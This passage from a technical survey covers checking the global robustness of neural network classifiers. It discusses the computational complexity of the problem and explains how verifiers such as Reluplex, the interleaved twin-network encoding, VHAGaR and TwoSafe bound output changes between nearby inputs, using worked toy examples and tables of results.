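Under ℓ2, the condition that two inputs lie within ε of each other is quadratic, so Wurm's linear program no longer describes the problem. The problem doesn't become easier, though. When the 3-SAT formula is unsolvable, no two inputs to its network violate robustness at any distance, so the reduction works for any norm if ε is at least the distance from the centre to a corner. For local queries, Wurm translates from ℓ1 or ℓ∞ to other norms by adding layers at the front that map every input into the original ball.

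(ε, δ)-global robustness as defined here, which bounds each score separately, is in co-NP under ℓ2 too. Wurm suspects that ℓ2 makes the problem much harder than co-NP, since it leads to general polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, but this definition avoids them. Once the list of active ReLUs is fixed, finding the closest pair of inputs whose scores differ by at least δ means minimising a convex quadratic function under linear constraints. Exact polynomial-time algorithms for this have existed since about 1980. If the minimum distance isn't ε, the answer is almost immediate, and if it is, solving one more linear program settles it. The argument doesn't cover a definition that also measures the change in the outputs with ℓ2, because that condition isn't convex.

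Sigmoid activations, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), cause a more basic difficulty. Their outputs are usually irrational, and Wurm points out that there may be no way to decide exactly which of two scores is larger. Such questions resemble Tarski's exponential problem, the open question of whether an algorithm can decide every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication and the exponential function. Softmax confidence with more than two classes also involves sums of exponentials, which is another reason to check margins instead.

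Approximation avoids this difficulty. *A Domain-Theoretic Framework for Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks* (Zhou, Shaikh et al., 2022) presents an algorithm that can compute a network's Lipschitz constant over a region to any desired accuracy. It works for differentiable networks, such as those with sigmoids, and for ReLU networks in general position, a condition that Jordan and Dimakis show almost every ReLU network meets. Refining the estimate will eventually show whether the constant is at most 2 if its true value is 1.9 or 2.1, but may never do so if it is exactly 2. The algorithm can also take a very long time, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as not scalable.

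### Questions that alternate between "some" and "every"

Global robustness concerns every x and every y, but this adds nothing to the logical form, because "every x and every y" just means "every pair". Difficulty rises when "some" and "every" alternate. Consider whether a network is robust at any input at all:

there is an x₀ such that, for every x within ε of x₀, class(f(x)) = class(f(x₀))

Someone who answers "yes" can name x₀, but checking that answer is itself a co-NP question. Σ₂ᴾ is the class of questions of the form "Is there some u such that, for every v, a polynomial-time check succeeds?" Π₂ᴾ contains the questions with "every" first and "some" second. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) gives the formal definitions. Adding more alternations between "some" and "every" gives Σ₃ᴾ, Π₃ᴾ and so on, and together these classes form the polynomial hierarchy. Researchers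 believe that each level is strictly harder than the one below, but nobody has proved it.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) puts an upper bound on the complexity of each question by counting the alternating quantifier blocks needed to state it. Deciding statements with k such blocks is complete for level k of the polynomial hierarchy if the conditions are linear, and a linear formula can describe a ReLU network. Deciding whether a robust input exists is therefore in Σ₂ᴾ.

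A modified 3-SAT network shows that this upper bound is tight when the domain is the unit cube. The network is built from a formula with two groups of variables, u and v. *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* (2023) recalls that it is Σ₂ᴾ-complete to decide whether some u makes the formula false for every v. Let ε = ¼, and let the network treat a u-input as fully true at ¾ or above and fully false at ¼ or below, so that a u-input of 0 or 1 keeps its truth value throughout the ball. The network first passes each v-input through a zigzag function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back over every interval of length ¼, so every ball contains both truth values. It does the same for an extra variable w, which forms a clause of its own.

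The network predicts "alarm" when its output is above the number of clauses minus ½, which happens only when the assignment makes every clause true. Every ball contains inputs where w is false and there is no alarm, so a robust input must have no alarm anywhere in its ball. Such an input exists exactly when some choice of u makes the formula false for every v. For real networks, it is usually easy to show that a robust input exists, since certifying one image is enough.

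A more useful property is that every input lies within some distance r of a robust one, which would mean that the band of non-robust inputs is thin everywhere. Stating this property takes three alternating blocks of quantifiers (for all, there exists, for all), and counting them gives only an upper limit on how hard the property is to check.

| Question | Form | Difficulty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
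| Is the network robust at x₀? | every x | co-NP-complete | Wurm |
| Is it (ε, δ)-globally robust? | every x and y | co-NP-complete | Wurm |
| Is it robust at some input? | some x₀, every x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete on the unit cube | Block count and the modified 3-SAT network |
| Does every input have a robust input within r? | every x, some z, every y | In Π₃ᴾ, upper limit only | Block count |
| Do some weights make it robust at x₀? | some weights, every x | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* |
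| Does no smaller network compute the same function? | every smaller network, some x | In Π₂ᴾ, completeness open | Wurm |

The question about weights describes robust training at a single input. It is in Σ₂ᴾ only because *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification* limits how many digits the weights can have. If the weights can be any real numbers in a given set, the network multiplies unknown weights by unknown neuron values, so the conditions are no longer linear. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* concludes that a version of this real-weight problem in which an adversary chooses the set is outside the polynomial hierarchy.

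*ε-weakened Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) replaces the requirement that every input keep its class with a requirement that more than a given share of inputs do. On a finite grid of inputs, checking this is PP-complete, where PP is the class of questions about whether a majority of possible cases pass a quick check. PP contains both NP and co-NP, so deciding exactly whether enough inputs keep their class is at least as hard as deciding whether every input does. Random sampling can estimate the share quickly, but it can't settle cases where the share is very close to the threshold.

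## How do solvers check every pair of nearby inputs?

A solver that checks global robustness has to reason about two runs of the network at once. Most use a twin-network encoding, which puts two copies of the network into one problem, constrains their inputs to lie within ε of each other, and requires their outputs to differ by more than the allowed amount. The solver then searches for values that satisfy all of these constraints. Any solution gives a pair of inputs that violates robustness. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the network is globally robust.

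### Two copies in one problem

Take the toy network over the unit square with ε = 0.1, and call the inputs of the two copies x and y. The first neuron's input, x₁ + x₂, is never negative, so its ReLU changes nothing and we can leave it out. To find the largest possible change in the score, the solver has to maximise s − s′, where

s = x₁ + x₂ + z,  z = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

s′ = y₁ + y₂ + z′,  z′ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂)

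−0.1 ≤ x₁ − y₁ ≤ 0.1,  −0.1 ≤ x₂ − y₂ ≤ 0.1

and all four inputs lie between 0 and 1. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of s − s′, so decreases need no separate problem. The maximum is the smallest δ for which the network is (0.1, δ)-globally robust.

Everything here is linear except the two ReLUs. Mixed-integer programming deals with them by adding variables that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron z = ReLU(v) whose input v lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the constraints are

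z ≥ 0,  z ≥ v,  z ≤ u·a,  z ≤ v − l·(1 − a),  a is 0 or 1

If a = 1, the constraints force z = v, and v can't be negative because z ≥ 0. If a = 0, they force z = 0, and v can't be positive because z ≥ v. The variable a records whether the ReLU is active, so a stable neuron doesn't need one. For both ReLUs in the toy problem, l = −1 and u = 1.

The solver first lets a and a′ take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. The maximum of this relaxed problem is 0.7, reached for example at x = (0.6, 0.6) and y = (0.5, 0.5), where a = ½ allows z = 0.5 although ReLU(0) = 0. So no pair changes the score by more than 0.7. The solver then splits the problem into the cases a = 0 and a = 1. The linear program for each case has a maximum of 0.2, and the pair (0.8, 0.3) and (0.7, 0.3) reaches that value, so the search ends after one split.

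Most of the initial bound of 0.7 does not depend on ε. With ε = 0.001, the relaxed problem still returns 0.502, although the true maximum is 0.002. The gap arises because the relaxation lets z and z′ vary independently, each within its own band. In a larger network these errors accumulate from layer to layer, and the solver may have to split on many neurons before its bound becomes useful.

### The global query in Reluplex

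In 2017, Katz and colleagues proposed running two copies of the network side by side in their solver, Reluplex. The solver searches for two inputs x and y that violate the robustness property, meaning they are within ε of each other but |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)| ≥ δ for at least one class i. Any solution is therefore a counterexample. A solver can check the classes one at a time.

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, and uses no 0-or-1 variables. It stores each ReLU as two variables, one for its input and one for its output. It first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, without requiring each output to equal the ReLU of its input. It then repairs the pairs that don't match, one by one.

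Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The goal is to find an x between 0 and 1 that gives an output between 0.5 and 1. All variables start at 0, so the output is too small, and Reluplex raises it to 0.5. To keep the sum correct, it sets the first ReLU's output to 0.5, but that ReLU's input is still 0. Raising the input to 0.5 repairs this ReLU. The linear equations then require x = 0.5 and an input of −0.5 to the second ReLU, whose output of 0 is already correct. Reluplex has found a solution without splitting any ReLU into cases. In their experiments, it split a ReLU only after repairing it five times.

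The procedure is sound and complete in theory, but the implementation used floating-point arithmetic for speed. Every 5,000 steps, it measured the accumulated rounding error and rebuilt its equations if the error exceeded 10⁻⁶. Katz and colleagues note that this increases confidence in the results but does not guarantee soundness. Rounding is a greater concern for a verdict of "robust", because anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on both inputs.

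### Encoding the difference between the copies

Wang, Huang and Zhu (2022), in *Efficient Global Robustness Certification of Neural Networks via Interleaving Twin-Network Encoding*, connect the two copies at every hidden neuron as well as at the inputs and outputs. For each neuron they add two variables: Δv, the difference between the copies before the ReLU, and Δz, the difference after it. A ReLU never decreases and never changes faster than its input, so Δz always lies between 0 and Δv. If Δv ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u, this gives the linear bounds

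l(u − Δv)/(u − l) ≤ Δz ≤ u(Δv − l)/(u − l)

In the toy problem, x₁ − x₂ and y₁ − y₂ differ by at most 0.2, so l = −0.2 and u = 0.2. Without any splitting, the score can then change by at most 0.3, compared with the bound of 0.7 that the basic encoding gave at the same stage. The new bound shrinks in proportion to ε, and is 0.003 when ε = 0.001.

Wang and colleagues use an example network with three ReLUs in two layers, inputs from −1 to 1, and ε = 0.1. The exact bounds on the change in output are ±0.2. Relaxing the two copies separately gives bounds of −2.85 and 1.5, and the interleaved version gives ±0.275.

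They also avoid solving the whole network at once by solving a small problem for each neuron that covers only the last two or three layers before it. This gives a range for the neuron's value and a range for its difference between the copies, and these ranges become input limits for the next layers. Decomposing the basic encoding this way loses the information that the copies started close together, and the bound in the example grows to ±1.5. The interleaved encoding preserves this information and gives a bound of ±0.3. The algorithm tightens the result further by keeping the 0-or-1 variables for the neurons whose relaxation is worst.

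The table shows their results on networks that predict a car's fuel consumption, with ε = 0.001. (The caption of the original table swaps the labels for Reluplex and mixed-integer programming. The running text gives the reading used here.)

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact mixed-integer program | Interleaved | Exact δ | Interleaved δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 |
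| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 |
| 16 | 8 hours | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 |
| 32 | over 24 hours | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 |
| 64 | over 24 hours | over 24 hours | 50 s | unknown | 0.0731 |

The interleaved bounds are 13% to 40% above the exact values. The approximation is slower than the exact program on the three smallest networks and saves time only on networks with at least 32 neurons.

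On MNIST classifiers with 1,416, 3,872 and 5,824 hidden neurons and ε = 2/255, the algorithm took 3.3 to 4.8 hours on a four-core computer. No exact value is available for comparison, so Wang and colleagues attacked the images in the dataset and recorded the largest change in the output they could cause. The algorithm's proven bounds were 1.7 to 2.9 times as large. The true value lies between the two figures, and the attacks can't narrow that range much because they searched only near real images.

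One score of the largest network has a bound of 1.52. If the other nine scores have bounds no larger than this, the class can't change at any input with a margin above 3.04. Wang and colleagues don't report how many images have such a margin, so it is hard to tell what these bounds imply for classification.

Their case study, which estimates a distance, is easier to interpret. A car follows another car and uses a network to estimate the gap from a 24 × 48 pixel camera image. Separate control calculations show that the car stays safe as long as the estimate is off by at most 0.14. The algorithm proves that changing every pixel by up to 2/255 moves the estimate by at most 0.0568. The network's worst error on unperturbed images in the dataset is 0.0730, and the total of 0.1298 is within the limit. However, the 0.0730 was measured on sampled images, so the safety argument is only partly a proof.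 In more than 1,000 minutes of simulated driving under attack, the error never exceeded 0.14 at 2/255. It sometimes did at 5/255, and at 10/255 about 17% of the simulations reached an unsafe state.

### Global properties for ordinary verifiers

Most verifiers accept one network and one box of inputs. Boetius and Leue express global properties in that form by adding two small auxiliary networks, which they construct by hand instead of training. A generator takes an input x and a shift t, each from a box, and outputs x together with x + t, clamped to the domain. Two copies of the original network process this pair. A checker then computes a number that is negative exactly when the pair violates the property. For (ε, δ)-global robustness this number is

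δ − maxᵢ |fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(y)|

ReLUs can compute all of the operations exactly, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a).

Wurm's translation of global queries into local ones applies the same idea to a single definition. Boetius and Leue extend it to several others, including Lipschitz bounds and Leino and colleagues' definition with an abstain label, ⊥. For the abstain definition, the checker must verify that x gets ⊥, or y gets ⊥, or both get the same class. It replaces each "and" in this condition with a minimum of score differences and each "or" with a maximum. For example, take the classifier with scores x and 0 that abstains when |x| ≤ 0.75, and the inputs 0.8 and −0.7. At −0.7 the ⊥ score is 0.05 and the highest other score is 0, so the condition "y gets ⊥" has the value 0.05. The other two conditions are negative, so the maximum is 0.05, which is positive, and the pair satisfies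 the definition.

The answer is as reliable and complete as the verifier used on the combined network. That verifier must support networks whose layers branch and rejoin, because x feeds into both copies. Boetius and Leue don't expect their method to replace specialised techniques, and they say the interleaved encoding is still needed. A general verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately will produce the same loose bounds as the basic twin encoding. The method is more useful for properties that have no specialised verifier, and for measuring how much specialised verifiers improve on it.

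### Adding softmax confidence

The confidence-based definitions also require solvers to handle softmax, which is neither linear nor a ReLU and which the standard tools didn't support. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues added softmax support to Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, for the asymmetric definition. Their verifier looks for two nearby inputs in different classes, at least one of which has confidence above τ.

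They replace softmax with a linearised over-approximation that depends only on the margin m between the two highest scores. With n classes, the true confidence lies between

1/(1 + (n − 1)e^(−m))  and  1/(1 + e^(−m))

and the verifier works with the upper end, which it approximates by straight segments. With more than two classes, it therefore treats some inputs as confident when they aren't, and it could return a pair that doesn't violate the definition. Proofs remain valid, because the verifier checks every input that is really confident and some others as well. The method is thus sound but incomplete. With two classes, only the straight segments introduce an error.

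A network that is robust at one threshold is also robust at every higher one, so Athavale and colleagues can find the lowest safe threshold by binary search. Starting from the range 0.5 to 1, seven runs locate it to within 0.004 if none times out. The same encoding can check fairness by requiring the two inputs to differ in a sensitive attribute, such as gender, and to be close in all the others. Athavale and colleagues tested the fairness check on four networks trained on public datasets, including the credit-scoring network whose guarantee may be empty.

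### VHAGaR: searching for the largest margin an attack can overcome

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier VHAGaR, presented in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, computes the minimal globally robust bound, the margin above which no allowed perturbation changes the class. Mixed-integer solvers don't accept a constraint of the form "for every input", so VHAGaR searches for the opposite, the largest margin that an attack can overcome:

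maximise m such that some x has a margin of at least m for class c, and some allowed perturbation x′ of x has a different class

The two answers differ only by the smallest step that the computer can represent.

For the class "high" in the toy network, with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.2. At (0.725, 0.3) the score is 1.45, which is 0.2 above the cut-off of 1.25, and lowering x₁ by 0.1 brings the score down to exactly the cut-off. The largest margin that "high" reaches anywhere in the unit square is 0.75, so the bound is about 27% of the maximum. VHAGaR's results use the same kind of percentage. An (ε, δ) verifier would find δ = 0.2 and guarantee the class only for margins above 2δ = 0.4, twice the bound. Such verifiers can lose precision in this way, but Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen go too far when they write that such verifiers can't determine whether the class changes.

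For each class the attacker might aim for, a separate program encodes two copies of the network using the ReLU constraints given earlier. The solver, Gurobi, maintains a lower and an upper bound while it runs. Every violating pair it finds raises the lower bound, and every part of the search space it rules out can reduce the upper bound. A user can stop at any time and keep the interval between the bounds. With unlimited time the bounds meet, so the method is complete in principle.

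### Dependencies between the copies

VHAGaR shrinks the search by working out how corresponding neurons in the two copies must relate. Suppose the perturbation blackens one pixel. Every neuron that doesn't depend on that pixel has the same value in both copies, so it needs one 0-or-1 variable instead of two. A neuron that depends on the pixel through a positive weight can't be larger in the perturbed copy, so if its ReLU is inactive in the original, it is inactive there too.

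Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen illustrate this with a 4 × 4 image. Each of the four neurons in the first layer takes a 2 × 2 block of pixels as input, and only one block contains the blackened corner. The other three neurons have the same values in both copies of the network, which removes three 0-or-1 variables. In the next layer, one neuron gives the affected neuron a weight of 1, and its value can only decrease. The other gives it a weight of −1, and its value can only increase.

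Perturbations that affect every pixel can also create dependencies. Brightening adds the same amount to each pixel, so the sum of a first-layer neuron's weights shows whether its input rises, falls or stays the same. In the toy network, the weights of x₁ − x₂ sum to 0, so brightening leaves this neuron unchanged as long as neither input is clipped at 1. When the signs don't show how a neuron changes, VHAGaR compares the neuron's limits in the two copies, or solves a small optimisation problem to find the largest and smallest difference between them. VHAGaR adds only relations that must hold, so these steps never exclude a real violation.

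### An attack without a starting image

The solver also runs faster if it starts with a good lower bound. Ordinary adversarial attacks look for a perturbation to a given image. Here no image is given, so VHAGaR finds a lower bound with a "hyper-adversarial attack" that adjusts both the image and the perturbation.

The search starts with the dataset plus an equal number of random images. Among the images that the network assigns to class c, it picks 10,000 whose margins are spread evenly over the full range, because nobody knows in advance which margin is close to the answer. Gradient steps then adjust each image and its perturbation together, raising the image's margin while pushing the perturbed version into the target class. In a small example, six starting images with margins from 1 to 6 all converge to a margin of 2, which is the exact answer.

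The best pair found by the attack gives the solver a lower limit, and the solver can discard any part of the search that can't exceed it. The attack also provides hints about where to start. If a ReLU is active in more than 95% of the successful images, the solver starts its search with that ReLU active. A wrong hint slows the search but can't make the result incorrect.

### What VHAGaR could prove

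VHAGaR covers seven perturbations: ℓ∞ changes, brightness, contrast, black squares, patches of arbitrary values, shifts, and rotation by a fixed angle. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested it on six image classifiers with 20 to 2,077 neurons, and gave the solver three hours for each pair of class and target class. The input domain contains every possible image, including noise.

The table shows selected results. Bounds are percentages of the largest margin the network can reach on any image. The last column gives the largest margin on an image in the dataset, on the same scale. Fashion-MNIST is a dataset of small pictures of clothing.

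| Network | Perturbation | Bound | Minutes | Largest margin in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 | 73% |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 | 30% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 | 42% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | 5 × 5 black square near the centre | 18–19% | 2.4 | 42% |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Shift by 1 to 3 pixels | 99% | 3.5 | 42% |
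| Fashion-MNIST, 550 neurons | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 | 46% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | 9 × 9 black square in the corner | 24–25% | 7.4 | 43% |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Patch of up to 9 × 9 near the centre | 51–62% | 63 | 43% |

The lower and upper limits differ by at most one percentage point in 37 of the 50 combinations of network and perturbation in the main tables. The largest gap is 35 points, for brightness on Fashion-MNIST. The number of neurons doesn't reliably predict the solving time, since the solver finished the ℓ∞ problem for the 2,077-neuron network in minutes but ran out of time on the one with 550. The time also depends on the type of perturbation. On the 550-neuron MNIST network, each of the six problems with black squares or patches took less than four minutes on average, while the two with ℓ∞ changes took almost the full three hours. The main tables contain no ℓ∞ result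 for CIFAR-10.

A tight bound is of little use if it exceeds the largest margin in the dataset, because the guarantee then covers none of the dataset's images. This happens in the first row and for shifts, where the bound is far above the largest margin. Averaged over all the experiments, the upper limit is 0.9 times the largest margin in the dataset, or 0.69 times without shifts and rotations, so the guarantee covers only the most confidently classified images. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen don't report what share of images that is. They find the high bounds for shifts counterintuitive, since people barely notice such a change. The bounds are probably high because the domain includes every pattern, such as a fine checkerboard, where a one-pixel shift turns every white square black and every black square white.

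The targeted bounds are more informative. With a 5 × 5 black square, an image of a 5 can't be misclassified as a 4 if its margin exceeds 2, but the margin must exceed 13 to rule out a 0. Running the verifier on one 4 × 4 patch at a time also shows which parts of the image are most vulnerable. For images of a 0, these are mostly near the centre, though a background patch can also change the class.

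### How much of the speed-up is real?

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen report an average gap between the limits of 1.9 for VHAGaR, against 154.7 for Marabou, and a speed-up of 130.6 times. The unit appears to be percentage points of the network's largest margin. Every average upper limit for Marabou in the main tables is above 100%, and no image has a margin that large, so on average Marabou proved nothing about any image. This is strong evidence that a general solver can't handle the problem unaided. It is weaker evidence of how VHAGaR would compare with a specialised rival, because Marabou answers yes-or-no questions and Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had to add a binary search to make it compute a bound.

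VHAGaR was on average 78.6 times as fast as the plain mixed-integer program, but the speedup varied widely across the six cases tested. For a 3 × 3 black square and a 3 × 3 patch, the plain program reached its three-hour limit while VHAGaR finished in under a minute, making it at least 200 times as fast. For the brightness changes and a shift, it was between 2 and 5 times as fast. The dependencies account for most of the gain. Removing only the attack made the verifier 1.7 times slower on average and left the final limits unchanged.

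### Which results have later tools overtaken?

The tools return different kinds of answers, which makes them hard to rank.

| Tool | Answer | Largest network reported | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reluplex, by Katz and colleagues | Proof or violating pair for a given δ | A few dozen nodes | On paper |
| Interleaved encoding, by Wang and colleagues | Upper limit on δ | 5,824 hidden neurons | No |
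| Auxiliary networks, by Boetius and Leue | Depends on the verifier used | Depends on the verifier used | If the verifier is |
| Confidence-based verifier, by Athavale and colleagues | Proof or possible violating pair for a given τ | Four networks on public datasets | No |
| VHAGaR, by Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen | Interval for the minimal bound | 2,077 neurons | Given unlimited time |

Solvers can now handle networks larger than the few dozen nodes that limited Reluplex. By 2022, an exact mixed-integer program could solve in 74 seconds a problem that Reluplex couldn't finish in a day, and the interleaved encoding had reached thousands of neurons by giving up exactness. Athavale and colleagues' 2026 verifier checks a margin instead of using their 2024 softmax approximation.

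It is less clear how VHAGaR compares with the interleaved encoding. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen couldn't test them side by side because the interleaved encoding's code wasn't available, and the two methods compute different quantities on different networks. More recent tools, including TwoSafe, RaVeN and SABRE, bound the difference between two runs directly, as the interleaved encoding does.

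## How do tools that bound the difference between two runs reach larger networks?

RaVeN, TwoSafe and SABRE compute a range for the difference between two runs at every neuron and carry these ranges forward layer by layer. This takes far less computation than an exact search over both copies of the network. It works because two runs that start from nearby inputs often stay close, even when each neuron's own value varies widely over the domain.

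### Why subtracting two separate bounds is loose

Take the toy network over the unit square with ε = 0.1. The zonotope calculation by Athavale and colleagues shows that the score of any single input lies between 0 and 3, so two scores differ by at most 3. The true maximum is 0.2. With ε = 0.001 the true maximum falls to 0.002, but the bound is still 3, because nothing in the calculation depends on ε. (Their worked example encloses the unstable ReLU in a band twice as wide as it needs. The narrower band gives 2.5 instead of 3.)

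We can instead bound the difference between the two runs directly. Each input changes by at most 0.1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 0.2. A ReLU's output never changes by more than its input does, so the score changes by at most 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Even this crude bound shrinks in proportion to ε.

| Bound on the change in the toy network's score | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Bound each run, then subtract | 3 | 3 |
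| Two relaxed copies in one linear program, without splitting | 0.7 | 0.502 |
| Range for the difference at each neuron | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| Linear bounds on the difference | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| True maximum | 0.2 | 0.002 |

When a verifier bounds each run separately, every unstable ReLU adds an error that depends on how much the neuron varies over the domain. Bounding the difference directly makes the error depend instead on how much the neuron can change between two nearby inputs. Deep networks remain difficult because the difference still grows from layer to layer. For example, a neuron with 50 inputs and weights of 1 or −1 can turn a difference of 0.01 in each input into a difference of 0.5.

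### RaVeN's bounds

RaVeN, a verifier by Banerjee, Xu and Singh, uses the linear bounds from the interleaved encoding of Wang and colleagues. There, Δv is the difference between a neuron's inputs in the two runs, and Δz is the difference between its outputs. Since Δz always lies between 0 and Δv, the possible pairs (Δv, Δz) fill two triangles that meet at 0, and the bounds are two lines that enclose both. For the second neuron of the toy network, Δz lies between ½Δv − 0.1 and ½Δv + 0.1. Adding the change in x₁ + x₂ gives

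change in score ≤ 1.5Δx₁ + 0.5Δx₂ + 0.1 ≤ 0.3

RaVeN also uses the range of the neuron in each run, as Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*. If the ReLU is inactive in both runs, Δz is 0 however large Δv is. If it is active in both, Δz equals Δv. If it is inactive in one run, Δz depends only on the other run's output, and the usual bounds for a single ReLU apply. But over a whole domain, many neurons are unstable in both runs, and for these RaVeN has to use the band between the two lines. It makes one pass through the network, and if the final bound is too loose, the result is inconclusive.

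### Zonotopes for the difference

TwoSafe, from Athavale and colleagues' 2026 paper, tracks the difference between two runs with zonotopes. It extends VeryDiff, from *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024). VeryDiff compares two networks on the same input, such as the original and pruned versions of a network.

The directions of movement in a zonotope are called generators, and each has a coefficient between −1 and 1. For example, an input between 0 and 1 is 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is the coefficient. VeryDiff passes three zonotopes through the layers, one for each run and one for the difference between them. All three share the same coefficients.

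If both runs use the same weights and biases, the biases cancel, and the difference after a weighted sum is the same weighted sum of the differences before it. At an unstable ReLU, VeryDiff rewrites ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) as ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), where Δ = x − y is the difference entering the ReLU, and bounds that expression.

Athavale and colleagues illustrate this with two copies of the toy network that receive the same input. Approximating the unstable ReLU adds a separate error term in each run, so subtracting the two zonotopes gives a difference of up to 1 in either direction, although the runs are identical. The difference zonotope gives exactly 0, because Δ is 0 at the ReLU's input.

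Tracking the difference between two networks doesn't help with every property. On MNIST networks, it let VeryDiff verify larger input regions when checking that the two networks' outputs stay close. It also helped in some tests that considered only confident predictions. But it slowed down the check that two networks always choose the same class. Where the top two scores are almost equal, even a very small difference can change the class, so a bound on the difference does little to prove that the class stays the same.

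### Three encodings that fail

VeryDiff starts with a difference of 0 because both networks receive the same input. For global robustness the inputs differ, and the starting zonotopes must contain every pair of inputs within ε of each other and preferably no other pairs. Athavale and colleagues use a single input between 0 and 1, with ε = 0.1, to show how three simple encodings go wrong.

Suppose both runs share one coefficient, so x and y both equal 0.5 + 0.5p, and the difference zonotope is 0.1q. The difference zonotope allows a gap of 0.1, but x and y are always equal, so the encoding excludes the pair (0, 0.1). This encoding is unsound because a verifier could declare a network robust even if that pair violates the property.

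If the runs instead have independent coefficients, with x = 0.5 + 0.5p and y = 0.5 + 0.5q, their difference 0.5p − 0.5q ranges from −1 to 1, whatever ε is. A linear program could impose the limit ε after the last layer, but the bounds would already be very loose by then. Writing the difference as 0.1r, with its own coefficient r, enforces the limit from the start, but the difference is then no longer expressed in terms of p and q. This loosens the ranges that the ReLU step needs for expressions such as Δ − ½x, which is bounded between −0.6 and 0.1 although its true range is −0.55 to 0.05.

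The remaining option is to add the perturbation to one run only, so x = 0.5 + 0.5p and y = 0.5 + 0.5p + 0.1q. This is sound, but y now ranges from −0.1 to 1.1, and the verifier may report a violation at an input outside the domain. Reducing 0.5p to 0.4p in both formulas keeps y between 0 and 1, but x then covers only 0.1 to 0.9, so the encoding is unsound again.

### Splitting ε between the two runs

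TwoSafe gives half of ε to each run:

x = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05a

y = 0.5 + 0.45p + 0.05b

x − y = 0.05a − 0.05b

The shared coefficient p sets a point between 0.05 and 0.95. The coefficients a and b move x and y independently by up to 0.05 from that point. Athavale and colleagues call the result a differential halo zonotope, after the halo of inputs around each shared point. For a domain with centre c and half-width r, the general form is x = c + (r − ε/2)p + (ε/2)a. The form for y has b in place of a.

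Every choice of coefficients in this encoding puts x and y between 0 and 1 and at most 0.1 apart. The encoding can also produce every such pair, because some point between 0.05 and 0.95 is within 0.05 of both values. For example, p = −1, a = −1 and b = 1 give the pair (0, 0.1). Athavale and colleagues checked the proof with Isabelle, a program that verifies mathematical proofs step by step. The encoding also gives the exact range for Δ − ½x. A network with several inputs uses a separate p, a and b for each one, so 561 inputs need 1,683 coefficients before the first layer.

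### Checking confidence with linear programs

After the last layer, TwoSafe asks whether the zonotopes allow a confident prediction of class j in one run and class k in the other. For each ordered pair of different classes, it solves a linear program whose variables are the coefficients. The constraints are

sⱼ(x) ≥ sₗ(x) + ln(τ₁/(1 − τ₁))  for every other class l

sₖ(y) ≥ sₗ(y) + ln(τ₂/(1 − τ₂))  for every other class l

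s(x) − s(y) = the difference zonotope

where s(x) and s(y) are the lists of scores. For the symmetric form of confidence-based robustness, τ₁ and τ₂ both equal τ. For the asymmetric form, τ₂ = 0.5, so the second margin is ln 1 = 0 and the second run can have any confidence. If none of the programs has a solution, no violation exists.

A network with five classes has 20 ordered pairs of classes (j, k). To save time, TwoSafe first leaves out the constraint on class k. If class j can't reach the threshold even then, every pair that starts with j is safe.

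In the toy network, "low" has a constant score of 1.25. With a required margin of m, a symmetric violation needs a score of at least 1.25 + m in one run and at most 1.25 − m in the other, a difference of at least 2m. For ε = 0.1, the difference bound of 0.3 rules this out when m is above 0.15, which proves the symmetric form for every τ above about 0.537. The exact limit is about 0.525. If we use only the score's range in each run separately, 0 to 3, we can prove nothing until m exceeds 1.25, or τ exceeds 0.777. No input in the unit square has a confidence above 0.777, so that proof would be vacuous.

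When a program has a solution, TwoSafe converts the coefficients into two inputs and runs the network on them. If the inputs violate the property, TwoSafe reports them as a counterexample. Otherwise the solution is an artifact of the approximation, and TwoSafe splits the problem into two parts and tries again.

### Splitting generators instead of inputs

Splitting the domain at 0.5 would miss pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the split, such as 0.48 and 0.52, so TwoSafe splits the range of a generator's coefficient instead. This halves the generator and shifts the centre by the halved generator, in opposite directions for the two halves of the range.

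If we cut the range of p at 0, the half with negative p contains inputs from 0 to 0.55, and the half with positive p contains inputs from 0.45 to 1. The halves overlap by 0.1, which is ε, so every pair of inputs within ε of each other lies entirely in at least one half. For example, both halves contain the pair (0.48, 0.52). The overlap serves the same purpose as widening the cells in a tiling. TwoSafe can also cut the range of a or b, which reduces how far one input can move from the shared point.

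To choose a cut, TwoSafe estimates how strongly each initial generator affects the result. It rescales these estimates because the shared generators are usually much larger than the others (0.45 against 0.05 here).

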